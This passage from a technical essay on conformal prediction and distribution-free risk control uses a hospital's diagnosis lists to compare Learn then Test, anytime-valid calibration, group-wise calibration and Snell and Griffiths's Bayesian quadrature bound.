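The argument about λ* fails when a more cautious threshold can increase the loss. Suppose the hospital counts a scan as a failure if the list omits the true diagnosis or has more than five entries. Raising λ reduces omissions but makes more lists too long. The risk may be acceptable only at some middle range of thresholds, or at none.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold on a list fixed in advance, the hospital tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α. It computes a p-value, which is an upper bound on the probability of seeing so low a calibration loss if the hypothesis were true. If the hospital rejects the hypothesis, it certifies the threshold. The probability of certifying any threshold whose risk exceeds α must be at most 1 − β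 across the whole list.

The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the allowed failure probability by the number of tests. If the hospital tests 101 thresholds at 95% confidence, each p-value must be at most 0.05/101, or about 0.0005. With 99 scans and a 10% target, a certified threshold can then have at most 1 failure, compared with 4 if the hospital tested only a single threshold fixed in advance.

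Fixed-sequence testing avoids most of this loss. The hospital orders the thresholds before it looks at the calibration scans, starting with the one it considers most promising. It tests each at the full 5% level and stops at the first one that fails. The first bad threshold in this order is fixed in advance, like λ* in the earlier argument. The hospital can certify a bad threshold only if this one passes its test, which has a probability of at most 5%. So the hospital can certify a threshold with up to 4 failures if all the earlier ones passed.

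The hospital can use prior knowledge to choose the order in which it tests thresholds. If an earlier version of the model worked best at λ = 0.8, the hospital can begin there. A poor guess may leave it with no certified threshold, but it cannot invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee covers all the certified thresholds together, so the hospital can choose any of them, such as the one that gives the shortest lists on the same scans.

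Learn then Test avoids the excess over the target that conformal risk control allows for such losses, but it may not certify any threshold. It can also control several risks at once by testing each threshold separately for each risk. In one experiment, Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated an image classifier on 8,000 images. They set limits of 5% on how often it wrongly rejected ordinary images as unfamiliar and 1% on how often its answer lists omitted the true class. At a confidence level of 90%, a version of the method that moves the error allowance between neighbouring settings violated the limits in 10% of random splits, the maximum permitted. They also tried bounds that hold at all thresholds at once, as in the data-adaptive approach, but these performed poorly.

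### Why the loss needs a ceiling

All the methods for partial losses so far require a known loss bound B. This requirement comes from the problem itself rather than the particular formulas. Suppose the hospital measures loss as the compensation it has to pay, in euros, and knows of no upper limit. None of its 99 calibration cases led to a claim. The model's errors may never cost anything, or one case in 10,000 may lead to a claim of M euros. Even if the second is true, 99% of calibration sets would contain no claim, so the hospital can hardly distinguish the two possibilities from its calibration data.

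The average loss in the second case is M/10,000. That is €1,000 per patient if M is €10 million, and it grows without limit as M increases. Suppose the hospital's method reports a finite limit U whenever none of the 99 calibration cases has a claim. If M is more than 10,000 times U, the average loss exceeds U, and the method fails for 99% of calibration sets when only 5% may fail. To be valid for every possible M, the method must report an infinite limit whenever the calibration set has no claims.

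Bates and colleagues derive the general form of this result from a 1956 theorem by the statisticians R. R. Bahadur and L. J. Savage. Suppose a method gives a valid upper confidence bound on the mean for every distribution of non-negative losses with a finite mean. Then its bound is infinite with probability at least β, even when the true losses are all small. More data does not help, because a larger sample can still miss an even rarer and larger loss.

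The hospital can avoid the problem by limiting the share of patients who cost more than €10,000 instead of the average cost. This share is the average of a loss that is either 0 or 1, so the bound B is 1. However, limiting the share does not limit how far above €10,000 those patients' costs can go. To limit the average cost itself, the hospital needs an upper bound on the cost of any patient, which it cannot learn from the calibration set. An insurance contract that caps each claim would supply this bound.

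Another option is to assume a limit on the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and use a bound from Bates and colleagues that works under this assumption. In the compensation example the coefficient is about 100, so assuming that it is at most 5 would exclude the dangerous case. But 99 cases without a claim provide no evidence for this assumption. A distribution-free limit on an average loss therefore depends on some prior knowledge about the worst cases, even when its user considers it purely empirical.

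### Calibration data that keep arriving

The guarantees above apply to one calibration set whose size is fixed in advance, but a hospital may label more scans each month and recompute its threshold. If each monthly threshold has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low during the year can be considerably higher. Hultberg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if calibration continues forever with the usual corrections for a fixed sample size, the risk will almost surely exceed α infinitely often.

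Their method is anytime-valid, which means that with probability β the risk stays within α at every size of the growing calibration set. It uses the smallest threshold at which the average calibration loss is at most α − γₙ. For losses between 0 and 1 and a target of at most 50%, the safety margin is

γₙ = 1.44 √( α(1 − α) hₙ / n ), with hₙ = 2 ln(log₂(n/m) + 1) + ln(π² / (6(1 − β))).

The formula applies from sample size m, where the method first gives useful lists. The proof again uses only the losses at a fixed threshold like λ*, but now their average must stay close enough to α at every sample size. To ensure this, the method divides the growing sample into stages, each ending at twice the sample size where the previous one ended, and gives each stage a share of the allowed failure probability. Hultberg and colleagues also prove that no margin that shrinks at a faster rate can work.

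For the hospital's 10% target and 95% confidence, m is 66, so with fewer than 66 scans every list contains the whole catalogue. At 99 scans, the method allows no calibration misses, while the exact bound for a single calibration allows 4. At 1,000 scans, the method allows 64 and the exact bound allows 84. The relative difference is therefore much smaller for a large calibration set. In Hultberg and colleagues' image classification tests, a small increase in sample size compensated for the stricter limit on misses.

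A small hospital with a fixed schedule may do better with a simpler method. If it will recalibrate exactly 12 times, it can divide the 5% among the 12 occasions and use the Clopper–Pearson bound each time. With 99 scans, this allows 2 misses. The anytime-valid method is more useful when the number of recalibrations isn't known in advance, or when staff may decide to recalibrate after looking at the latest results.

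Hultberg and colleagues describe a similar method by Xu and colleagues (2024), which runs a separate betting process for each threshold and also lets a team choose which cases to label. Both methods require the patient population to stay the same while the data accumulate, which becomes less plausible over several years. Hultberg and colleagues extend their method to populations that differ between calibration and use, but the hospital would have to know how much more or less common each kind of case had become.

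## What knowledge about deployment can frequentist guarantees use?

Snell and Griffiths are partly right that frequentist guarantees have difficulty using prior knowledge. These methods can use facts, such as a ceiling on the loss or a patient's age group, and guesses about which diagnoses are likely. But they cannot relax the threshold based on an opinion that the model is probably good, because the guarantee has to hold even if that opinion is wrong.

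A smaller maximum loss B tightens the limit itself. Suppose the hospital combines its polyp model with a simpler tool that always marks at least half of every polyp, so B falls from 1 to 0.5. Hoeffding's margin is proportional to B, so with 99 images and 95% confidence it falls from 12.3 percentage points to 6.2. The hospital can then certify a 10% target if the average calibration loss is at most 3.8%. The gain is smaller under conformal risk control, where the 99 losses may total at most 9.5 instead of 9. Both methods require that no loss exceeds B, so a polyp that both tools miss entirely would void the guarantee.

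Staff can build knowledge about likely answers into the conformity score. Suppose they believe that fractures are three times as common among their emergency patients as in the vendor's data. Before calibrating, they can raise the model's score for fractures in those patients. On average, this makes the lists shorter if they are right and longer if they are wrong. Either way, the average miss rate stays within 10%, provided that staff chose the adjustment without looking at the 99 scans.

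Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that the best score for a diagnosis is 1 divided by its true probability given the scan. No other method that is valid for all exchangeable data gives shorter lists on average. A score affects the lists only through the order in which it puts diagnoses. If the model's scores are the true probabilities, the hospital's score, 1 minus the model's score, gives the same order and is therefore also optimal.

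Tibshirani and colleagues also give a short proof of the known result that any method whose guarantee holds for all exchangeable data is a form of conformal prediction with some score. Such a guarantee can therefore make little use of the earlier version's good record. Suppose the hospital trusts the record and uses the 85th smallest score as its threshold instead of the 90th. By the rank argument, the chance of a miss is then exactly 15% if no scores are tied, however good the record was. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) makes the general point that choosing a smaller rank at any sample size gives up the distribution-free guarantee.

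### Calibrating each group separately

Suppose the lists miss 2% of diagnoses for routine scans (group A) and 42% for emergency scans (group B). If 80% of scans are routine, the overall miss rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 42% = 10%, which meets the target. If the mix changes to 50/50, the overall miss rate rises to 22%, although the model is no worse on either kind of scan.

A hospital that knows which group each scan belongs to can compute a separate threshold for each group, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Vovk proves that this limits the average miss rate within each group. A new emergency scan is exchangeable with the emergency scans in the calibration set, so the rank argument applies within that group.

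With a 10% target for both groups, the miss rate for emergency scans falls from 42% to about 10%, but the rate for routine scans may rise from 2% to 10%. The emergency lists become longer and the routine lists shorter. The hospital can set a stricter target for routine scans if it wants to keep their miss rate low.

The overall limit now holds at any mix, so the hospital doesn't have to predict what share of next year's scans will be emergencies. It only needs the distribution of scans within each group to stay the same. If it knew the new mix, it could keep a single threshold and reweight the calibration scans, as in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019).

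The price is that each group has less data. At an 80/20 mix, the 99 scans divide into about 79 routine and 20 emergency scans. The Beta distribution gives the effect on a group's miss rate, for a 10% target and no tied scores:

| Calibration scans in the group | Threshold | Average miss rate | Miss rate that 1 calibration set in 20 exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none: return everything | 0% | 0% |
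| 9 | 9th smallest | 10.0% | 28.3% |
| 20 | 19th smallest | 9.5% | 21.6% |
| 79 | 72nd smallest | 10.0% | 16.0% |

The minimum of nine scans for a 10% target now applies to each group separately, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) notes. If a group makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients, a calibration set of 99 scans has a one-in-three chance of including fewer than nine from that group.

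A calibration-conditional guarantee needs more scans. At 95% confidence, each group needs at least 29, because a model with a 10% miss rate would have no misses in 28 scans 5.2% of the time. With 20 emergency scans, no useful threshold qualifies. If 20% of scans are from emergencies, the hospital would need about 145 scans in total to have 29 emergency scans.

Groups can also be defined by the correct answer, with a separate threshold for each diagnosis, so that the lists miss a rare disease no more often than a common one. *A Quiet Failure in Calibrated Virtual Screening* (2026) classified candidate drug molecules with a 10% target and the same conformity score as the hospital's. A single threshold covered the minority class less often than intended, and separate thresholds corrected this. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) reports that earlier research on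 unbalanced data found the same pattern.

The hospital has too few scans for this. Its 99 scans can supply nine cases each for at most 11 diagnoses, so if the catalogue has 200 diagnoses, at least 189 of them will appear on every list. As a compromise, the hospital could pool diagnoses into clusters and compute a threshold for each cluster, but the limit would then apply to the cluster as a whole. According to *Predicted Class Correction* (2026), training a model with calibration in mind improves its scores, but a guarantee for one class still requires calibration examples of that class.

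### Why no method can promise 10% for every scan

A patient belongs to many groups at once and would like a guarantee about their own scan. The strongest such guarantee is input-conditional coverage, which means that for every possible scan, the list has at least a 90% chance of containing the true diagnosis. Vovk and, in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, Lei and Wasserman (2012) proved that no useful distribution-free method can achieve this when exact repeats of an input have probability zero.

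1. Choose any possible scan, x. The calibration set almost certainly contains no exact copy of it.
2. Choose any diagnosis, for example gout. Imagine a second population that is identical to the real one except that every patient whose scan is exactly x has gout.
3. A method that keeps its promise in the second population must put gout on the list for x with a probability of at least 90%.
4. Calibration sets from the two populations look the same, because neither contains x. So the method must also list gout for x at least 90% of the time in the real population.
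5. The same argument applies to all 200 diagnoses, so the list for x contains at least 180 of them on average.

This is as long as the average list from the model that scored diagnoses at random. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that the hospital could do equally well by ignoring the scan and returning the whole catalogue 90% of the time and an empty list otherwise. When the prediction is a number with no upper or lower limit, such as a change in blood pressure, the average length of the interval is infinite.

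The argument requires that the population can be changed at a single scan. It doesn't apply to inputs that recur, such as a patient's sex and age band, because the hospital can calibrate on earlier patients with the same values. It also fails if the hospital assumes that similar scans have similar chances of each diagnosis. Lei and Wasserman divide the inputs into small regions and calibrate within each. Under smoothness conditions of this kind, coverage approaches the target at every input as the sample grows. The guarantee within each region holds at any sample size, even without those conditions.

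Tibshirani and colleagues recall that the textbook prediction interval has exactly its stated coverage at every input under a stronger assumption, namely that the answer is a linear function of the input plus normally distributed noise of constant variance. Knowledge about the form of the data can therefore give a guarantee that no distribution-free method can, but the guarantee may fail if the assumption is wrong.

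### Promises for many groups at once

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines a weaker requirement, that the target hold in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, without anyone specifying the groups in advance.

A simple way to do this is to replace the overall target α with αδ. If the lists miss at most 2% of all diagnoses, they cannot miss more than 10% in a group that contains a fifth of the patients. To reach 2%, the hospital would have to use the 98th smallest of its 99 scores instead of the 90th. To protect every group with a tenth of the patients, it would need the highest score, and for groups of 5% it would need at least 199 scans.

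For numerical predictions, Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better than this. The demand is so strict because "every group" includes groups that no doctor would think of. For example, if the scan fully determines the diagnosis and the threshold is fixed, one such group is all the patients whose diagnoses the lists miss, plus enough others to reach 20% of the population. Its miss rate is at most 10% only if the overall miss rate is at most 2%.

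Much more is possible if the team restricts the groups in advance. Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every named group and give each patient the highest threshold of any group they belong to. They measure the richness of the collection of groups by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. If each group consists of the patients within some distance of a central point, and d measurements describe a patient, the VC dimension is d + 1. The resulting intervals are close to the best of their type when the VC dimension is well below δn/(ln n)². For δ = 20%, this quantity is 0.9 with 99 cases and about 24 with 10,000.

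Taking the highest threshold can make lists longer than necessary. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees*, avoid this by starting from another way to write exact coverage at every input:

E[ f(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α)) ] = 0 for every function f.

Here X is the scan, Y is the true diagnosis and C(X) is the list. The term 1{…} is 1 if the list contains Y and 0 otherwise. Requiring this condition for every f is impossible in practice, so the method requires it only for a chosen set of functions. If f is always 1, the condition is the ordinary marginal guarantee. If f is 1 for children and 0 for adults, it is a guarantee for children. Groups defined this way may overlap. Other choices of f represent changes in the mix of inputs. The method then uses the chosen functions to fit a threshold that varies from patient to patient.

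For a group G in a collection of |G| groups, coverage is at least 1 − α and at most

1 − α + |G| / ((n + 1) · P(X ∈ G)).

With four groups, one of which contains 20% of patients, the excess for that group is at most 2 percentage points with 1,000 calibration scans. With 99 scans, the formula gives a limit of 20 points, which is no restriction because coverage can't exceed 100%. The limit on misses still holds in a small sample, but the lists may be much longer than necessary. A version that makes some inclusions at random achieves coverage of exactly 1 − α in every group. In simulations, Gibbs and colleagues found that an earlier method based on ordinary quantile regression could fall well short of its target even in fairly large samples.

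Later methods allow more kinds of groups or control a different quantity. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) allows overlapping groups that depend on both the input and the answer, such as children with fractures. Its guarantee holds with a stated probability over calibration sets, but the error bound can be large. With 10,000 calibration cases and 95% confidence, one term of the bound is already 13 percentage points for a group that makes up 20% of cases. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) limits an average of the coverage errors at individual inputs, so errors at some inputs can still be large.

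### How the list depends on other patients

*Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* (Datta, Polson and colleagues, 2025) objects to treating conformal output as knowledge about a particular case. Its first argument is that the output depends on the mix of patients in the calibration set. Suppose the hospital uses one threshold for all scans. A calibration set with more emergency scans contains more high scores, so the threshold is higher. A patient with a routine scan then gets a longer list, although the scan, the model and the relation between scans and diagnoses are unchanged.

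They call an inference rule extensional if its output depends only on the relation between inputs and answers, not on how common each input is. They prove that split conformal prediction is not always extensional. In their example, the input x lies between 0 and 1, and the answer is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 1 + x. The model correctly predicts 0 every time, and the conformity score is the size of the error. The example compares two populations, one in which all inputs are equally common and one in which low inputs are more common.

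With a large calibration set, the 90% conformal interval is about ±2.5 in the first population and ±2.1 in the second for every new input. The correct interval in both populations is ±1.6 at x = 0 and ±3.3 at x = 1. The conformal interval is therefore too wide at x = 0 and too narrow at x = 1, by amounts that depend on the calibration mix.

The problem in this example arises because the score doesn't account for how the errors vary with x, which the team may know. If the team divides each error by 1 + x, the scores have the same distribution at every input. The threshold is then about 1.6 in both populations, and the intervals have the correct width everywhere. In practice the team has to estimate how the errors vary, so some dependence on the mix of inputs usually remains. Datta and colleagues recommend calibrating separately for each group, which removes the dependence on the mix of groups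 but not on the mix of inputs within each group.

### The Dutch book argument

The second argument is about updating. A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable individually but that together lose money whatever happens. Bayesians often use it to test whether someone's probabilities are consistent with each other.

Conformal prediction gives a list of outcomes without a probability for each, so Datta and colleagues first have to turn the list into a set of beliefs. They use a rule proposed by the statistician Hill, under which, after someone has seen n values, the next value is equally likely to fall into any of the n + 1 gaps between and around them. This is the rank argument, except that it describes what to believe after seeing the values.

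The change matters even with one scan. Before the hospital knows either score, the second scan's score has a 50% chance of being higher than the first. If the first score turns out to be 0.999, on a scale that ends at 1, Hill's rule still assigns a 50% probability to the second being higher. Few people who knew the scale would agree, and no ordinary prior could give 50% for every possible first score.

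Lane and Sudderth proved in 1975 that anyone who follows this rule at every sample size is open to a Dutch book. Exactly one of an infinite list of cases must hold, and the person would give some event a higher probability after learning which one, whichever it was. Say the probability is 40% now and would be at least 50% in every case. An opponent buys a ticket from the person for 40 cents that pays €1 if the event happens, then sells it back for 50 cents when they learn which case holds. The person loses 10 cents in every case. This can't happen with ordinary probabilities, because the probability now is a weighted average of the probabilities in the separate cases.

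Datta and colleagues limit this argument to beliefs that someone builds from conformal output. The argument does not affect the coverage guarantee, and conformal prediction does not require users to adopt Hill's rule. They show that such problems can occur, but acknowledge that they do not measure how often or how severely the problems affect real systems. They recommend using a full probability model for anything that a team will update, transfer to a new setting or weigh in a decision, and applying conformal calibration as a final check.

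A frequentist can accept nearly all of this, because these methods were meant to be valid, not to express beliefs. Deliu and Liseo (2025) defend that aim in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*. They argue that coherent beliefs can still be wrong, and that a Bayesian interval based on a wrong model may contain the truth less often than it should, especially if the prior is strong. They point out that clinical trials under FDA supervision must control their long-run error rates even when the design is Bayesian. They favour combining the approaches, using a Bayesian model for the conformity score and conformal calibration to protect coverage if the prior is poor.

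The hospital's decision to approve the lists for general use is the kind of final check that Datta and colleagues have in mind. But to decide whether to biopsy a particular patient, the doctor needs the probability of each diagnosis given that patient's scan and history. The 90% figure doesn't provide this, because it is an average over patients and calibration sets.

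## How does the Bayesian quadrature method bound a model's loss?

Like the frequentist methods, Snell and Griffiths's method works with a black-box model, a calibration set and a known bound B on the loss. Conformal risk control reports a threshold that works on average over calibration sets. Snell and Griffiths instead use the losses the team actually observed to derive a range of plausible values for the model's risk.

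### The average loss as an area

If the hospital could line up all its future polyp images from smallest loss to largest and mark each one's position on a scale from 0 to 1, the quantile function K(t) would give the loss at position t. K(0.5) is the median loss, and K(0.9) is the loss that 90% of images do not exceed. K(t) never falls as t increases, because the images are in order of loss.

The area under this curve is the average loss, which is the risk. For example, if the diagnosis lists miss 10% of diagnoses, the curve is 0 up to position 0.9 and 1 after that, so the area is 0.1 × 1, or 10%.

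Each calibration loss is the height of the curve at one point, but the hospital doesn't know where on the curve that point is. If the model missed 20% of a polyp, the loss is 0.2, but the hospital can't tell whether that is typical or worse than 90% of future losses. It therefore has to estimate the area under the curve from 99 heights at unknown positions.

### Bayesian quadrature

Quadrature means estimating the area under a curve from its height at a few points. The trapezoid rule, for example, joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas underneath. It gives a single estimate and no indication of how far off it might be.

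Bayesian quadrature treats the unseen parts of the curve as uncertain. It has four steps.

1. Choose a prior over curves, which assigns more probability to some shapes than to others.
2. Measure the height of the curve at a few points.
3. Use Bayes' rule to get a posterior, which gives no weight to curves that miss those points.
4. Average the areas under the remaining curves to estimate the true area. The spread of these areas shows how uncertain the estimate is.

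Snell and Griffiths point out that some classical rules are special cases of Bayesian quadrature. For example, with a suitable prior over curves, the average in the fourth step is exactly the trapezoid rule. They looked for a similar relation in conformal prediction, in which a familiar rule would be the average of a fuller Bayesian answer.

The hospital can't follow the four steps directly because it doesn't know the positions of its points and its staff may not agree on a prior over curves. Snell and Griffiths handle the unknown positions with an old result about random gaps, and they avoid the need for an agreed prior by assuming the worst curve.

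### The gaps between the losses

Let F(ℓ) be the share of future cases with a loss of at most ℓ. The position of a calibration loss ℓᵢ is F(ℓᵢ). If the cases are independent draws and the losses vary continuously, these positions are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the model and the data. The hospital's 99 positions therefore behave like 99 points chosen independently and uniformly at random between 0 and 1. The uniform distribution of positions also gave the distribution of coverage for split conformal prediction.

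The 99 points cut the line into 100 gaps. Statisticians call the joint distribution of these gaps the uniform Dirichlet distribution, written Dir(1, …, 1) with a 1 for each gap. "Uniform" means that every way of dividing the line into 100 gaps is equally likely. To begin with, n independent uniform points have a constant joint density of 1. Sorting them combines n! orders into one, so the sorted points have a constant density of n!. Subtracting each sorted point from the next gives the gaps and preserves volume, so the gaps have the same constant density.

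Each gap has an average length of 1/(n + 1), but individual gaps vary a lot. The last gap is longer than g only if all n points land below 1 − g, which happens with probability (1 − g)ⁿ. With 9 points, the last gap averages 0.1. It has a 39% chance of exceeding 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding 0.283.

### The worst curve through the points

The curve never falls, so between two neighbouring points it can't be higher than the point on the right. After the last point it can't be higher than B. The highest possible curve is therefore a staircase that jumps to the next observed loss immediately after each point, and to B after the last one.

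Suppose the hospital has only three polyp images, with losses of 0, 0.2 and 0.5, and B = 1. If their positions are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, the four gaps are 0.3, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1. The area under the staircase is

0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.34.

If the positions are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the gaps are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, and the area is 0.62. The three losses haven't changed, but the area is larger because more of the future cases are worse than any the hospital has seen, and the staircase assigns all of them the maximum loss.

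Since the true gaps are unknown, Snell and Griffiths replace them with random gaps U₁, …, Uₙ₊₁ from the uniform Dirichlet distribution. Write ℓ₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ ℓ₍ₙ₎ for the sorted calibration losses, and set ℓ₍ₙ₊₁₎ = B. The upper loss variable is

L⁺ = U₁ℓ₍₁₎ + U₂ℓ₍₂₎ + … + Uₙ₊₁ℓ₍ₙ₊₁₎.

In other words, L⁺ is an average of the calibration losses and B with random weights.

This formula contains no prior over curves. The staircase is at least as high as every curve through the points, so its area is an upper limit under any prior. Snell and Griffiths conclude that, for any prior broad enough to allow the observed losses, the posterior probability that the risk is at most b is at least Pr(L⁺ ≤ b). They say this also holds when losses can be tied.

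The words "for any prior" depend on a further assumption. Snell and Griffiths acknowledge that their distribution for the gaps takes account of the order of the losses but not their values, from which a person with a real prior might also learn something about the gaps. The formula also has a frequentist justification. According to *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026), the same weighted sum gives a confidence bound that Learned-Miller and Thomas proposed in 2020 and that Vlassis and Thomas have now proved valid. *Exact, narrow and fast* (2026) credits the underlying conjecture to Gaffke.

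### Conformal risk control as the mean

The average length of each gap is 1/(n + 1), so the mean of L⁺ is

E(L⁺) = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ + B) / (n + 1).

Conformal risk control compares this quantity with the target, so it chooses the smallest λ at which the mean of L⁺ is at most α. B, which replaced the next patient's loss in the frequentist proof, is now the height of the last step of the staircase.

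Split conformal prediction follows when each loss is 0 or 1. If the threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score and no two scores are equal, the lists miss n − k calibration diagnoses. The mean of L⁺ is then (n − k + 1)/(n + 1), or 1 − k/(n + 1). This is at most α when k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), so the hospital's threshold is the 90th smallest of its 99 scores.

At that threshold, the lists miss 9 calibration diagnoses and the mean of L⁺ is exactly 10%. But L⁺ still has a 46% chance of exceeding 10%, the same as the chance that a hospital using split conformal prediction exceeds its target.

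### The new rule

Snell and Griffiths propose to use the whole distribution of L⁺. Their rule chooses the smallest λ for which

Pr(L⁺ ≤ α) ≥ β.

With α = 10% and β = 95%, at least 95% of the distribution of L⁺ must be at or below 10%.

For example, suppose there are nine calibration cases, all with a loss of 0, and B = 1. Every term of L⁺ except the last is then zero, so L⁺ equals the length of the last gap.

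1. The mean of L⁺ is 1/10, or 0.10, so conformal risk control accepts the threshold for a 10% target.
2. The probability that L⁺ is at most b is 1 − (1 − b)⁹.
3. Setting this to 0.95 gives (1 − b)⁹ = 0.05, so b = 1 − 0.05^(1/9) = 0.283.

The 95% bound on the risk is therefore 28.3%, nearly three times the mean. The probability that L⁺ is at most 10% is only 61%, so the new rule rejects the threshold. The rule would need 29 cases without a loss to accept a 10% target at 95% confidence.

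The frequentist calculation with the Clopper–Pearson bound also requires 29 cases, because the two rules give the same bound when every loss is 0 or 1. If the lists miss x of n diagnoses, L⁺ is the sum of x + 1 gaps and follows the Beta(x + 1, n − x) distribution, whose 95% point is the Clopper–Pearson bound. The hospital's threshold is therefore still the 95th smallest score, so the new rule doesn't shorten the diagnosis lists, though it changes how the hospital can interpret the 95%.

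When losses can be partial, L⁺ depends on how much they vary. Suppose the polyp model misses the same share of the polyp in each of 99 images. The only uncertainty in L⁺ then comes from the last gap, and the new rule accepts a 10% target if that share is at most 7.2%. If the model instead finds some polyps completely and misses others completely, it can miss at most 4 of the 99, or 4.0%. Conformal risk control allows an average calibration loss of up to 9.1% in both cases. The simple Hoeffding bound can't meet the 10% target in either case, because its margin alone is 12.3 percentage points.

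A computer can simulate L⁺ by drawing a random set of gaps and calculating the weighted average. It repeats this many times and counts how often the result is at most α. Snell and Griffiths used 1,000 draws. When the true probability is 95%, an estimate from 1,000 draws has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so a borderline threshold may pass or fail by chance. A hospital could run far more draws, since each one takes only about a hundred multiplications.

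### The experiments

The preprint has two experiments, one with artificial losses and one with photographs. The published version reports reruns of both, with slightly different results, and adds a third experiment on prediction intervals. Each experiment used 10,000 random trials and measured how often the risk at the chosen threshold exceeded the target. The new rule and the Hoeffding-based risk-controlling sets were meant to keep that rate below 5%.

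| Experiment | Rule | Over the limit, preprint | Over the limit, published version | Average set size or interval length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial losses | Conformal risk control | 20.92% | 21.20% | – |
| Artificial losses | Hoeffding-based sets | – | 0.00% | – |
| Artificial losses | New rule | 0.11% | 0.03% | – |
| Photographs (MS-COCO) | Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 45.05% | 2.93 |
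| Photographs (MS-COCO) | Hoeffding-based sets | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.57 |
| Photographs (MS-COCO) | New rule | 5.11% | 5.43% | 3.04 |
| Prediction intervals | Conformal risk control | – | 46.19% | 7.99 |
| Prediction intervals | Hoeffding-based sets | – | 0.0% | 14.29 |
| Prediction intervals | New rule | – | 3.42% | 9.50 |

The set sizes for the photographs are from the preprint. In the published version, the size for conformal risk control is 2.92 and the others are unchanged.

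In the artificial experiment, each calibration set had only 10 cases and the risk limit was a generous 40%. The loss in each case was the share of four random numbers between 0 and 1 that exceeded λ. The true risk is therefore 1 − λ, so a trial exceeds the limit whenever its λ is below 0.6. Snell and Griffiths could check this without test data.

The conformal risk control rule allows at most 13 of the 40 random numbers in a calibration set to exceed λ. The binomial formula gives a 21.1% chance that the resulting risk is over 40%, and the two simulated figures, 20.92% and 21.20%, differ from this only by chance.

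The new rule exceeded the limit in far fewer than the permitted 5% of trials, but it was very cautious. Its average risk was 17.6%, compared with 33.6% for conformal risk control and a limit of 40%. A team that knew each loss combined four independent yes-or-no outcomes could be less cautious by treating the 10 cases as 40 outcomes and using the Clopper–Pearson bound. It could then accept up to 10 failures out of 40, which gives an average risk of 26.8% and exceeds the limit in 3.5% of trials.

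The second experiment used MS-COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. A model listed the objects in each photograph, and the loss was the share of the photograph's objects missing from the list. Each trial used 1,000 photographs for calibration and 3,952 for testing. Compared with conformal risk control, the new rule produced lists about 4% longer, and the Hoeffding-based method produced lists about 22% longer.

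The new rule's failure rates of 5.11% and 5.43% are slightly above the permitted 5%, but they don't contradict the guarantee, which is about the true risk. The 3,952 test photographs give only an estimate of that risk. If the true risk exceeded the target in exactly 5% of trials, the measured risk would exceed it in about 7% under a normal approximation.

The task in the third experiment was to predict a number rather than a list. The input x was uniformly distributed between 0 and 4, and the answer was normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of x. Each method used 200 calibration cases to choose one interval, from −λ to λ, that should miss at most 10% of answers. The new rule's intervals were a third shorter than the Hoeffding-based ones. But each interval applied to every input, so one of average length, ±4.75, misses nearly a quarter of the answers at x = 4 and almost none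 at low x. Like the other calibration-conditional methods, the new rule limits only the average miss rate over inputs.

### Which comparisons are fair?

Conformal risk control guarantees only that the average risk stays within the target, not that the risk stays below it in 95% of trials. This guarantee held in the artificial experiment, where the average risk was 33.6% and the target was 40%. Angelopoulos and colleagues had also tested the method on MS-COCO with 4,000 calibration images and a 10% target, and found an average loss of 9.96%. When the average loss is this close to the target, the loss should exceed the target in nearly half of all trials. The figures of 20.92% and 43.76% show how little a single hospital can learn from an average guarantee, but they aren't evidence that the method failed.

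The comparison with the Hoeffding-based sets is fairer because both methods are meant to limit the failure rate to 5%. But the simple Hoeffding bound is a weak baseline, and Bates and colleagues themselves recommend tighter bounds.

This matters most for the prediction intervals, where the loss is 1 if the interval misses the answer and 0 otherwise. The new rule and the Clopper–Pearson bound both accept 12 misses in 200 cases, so they choose the same interval. By the binomial formula, this interval should exceed the limit in 3.2% of trials, close to the observed 3.42%. The average length therefore fell from 14.29 to 9.50 because an exact bound replaced a loose one, and a frequentist could have achieved the same reduction with Clopper–Pearson. For the photographs, where losses are partial, the new rule may have an advantage, but Snell and Griffiths didn't compare it with the betting-based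 bound that Bates and colleagues recommend for such losses.

### The astronaut's objection

Conformal risk control's guarantee holds on average over an imaginary population of calibration sets, but in these results one set in five leads to a risk above the target. Snell and Griffiths argue that a team should instead ask what is likely given the calibration data it has. Their preprint illustrates this with a quotation from Jaynes about an astronaut who cares about his own spacecraft, not an imaginary fleet. The published version drops the quotation but keeps the argument. In it, they call their result a "data-conditional guarantee", meaning a probability given the observed losses.

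The objection is a good reason not to rely on an average guarantee for a single deployment, but it is weaker against the frequentist calibration-conditional guarantee, which already limits how often an individual hospital goes wrong. With the diagnosis lists, a frequentist and a Bayesian using the new rule would choose the same threshold from the same 99 scans. The frequentist's 95% would describe the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, while the Bayesian's would describe the risk given these scans. The astronaut would prefer the Bayesian statement if it is true.

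The experiments can't show that the Bayesian statement is true, because they count failures over 10,000 calibration sets, which is the kind of imaginary population that Jaynes complained about. To test it, Snell and Griffiths would also have had to draw the loss distribution from a prior and then check the failure rate among trials with similar observed losses.

L⁺ bounds the average loss over all future patients, so even a true Bayesian statement would apply to the model and not to one patient's list.

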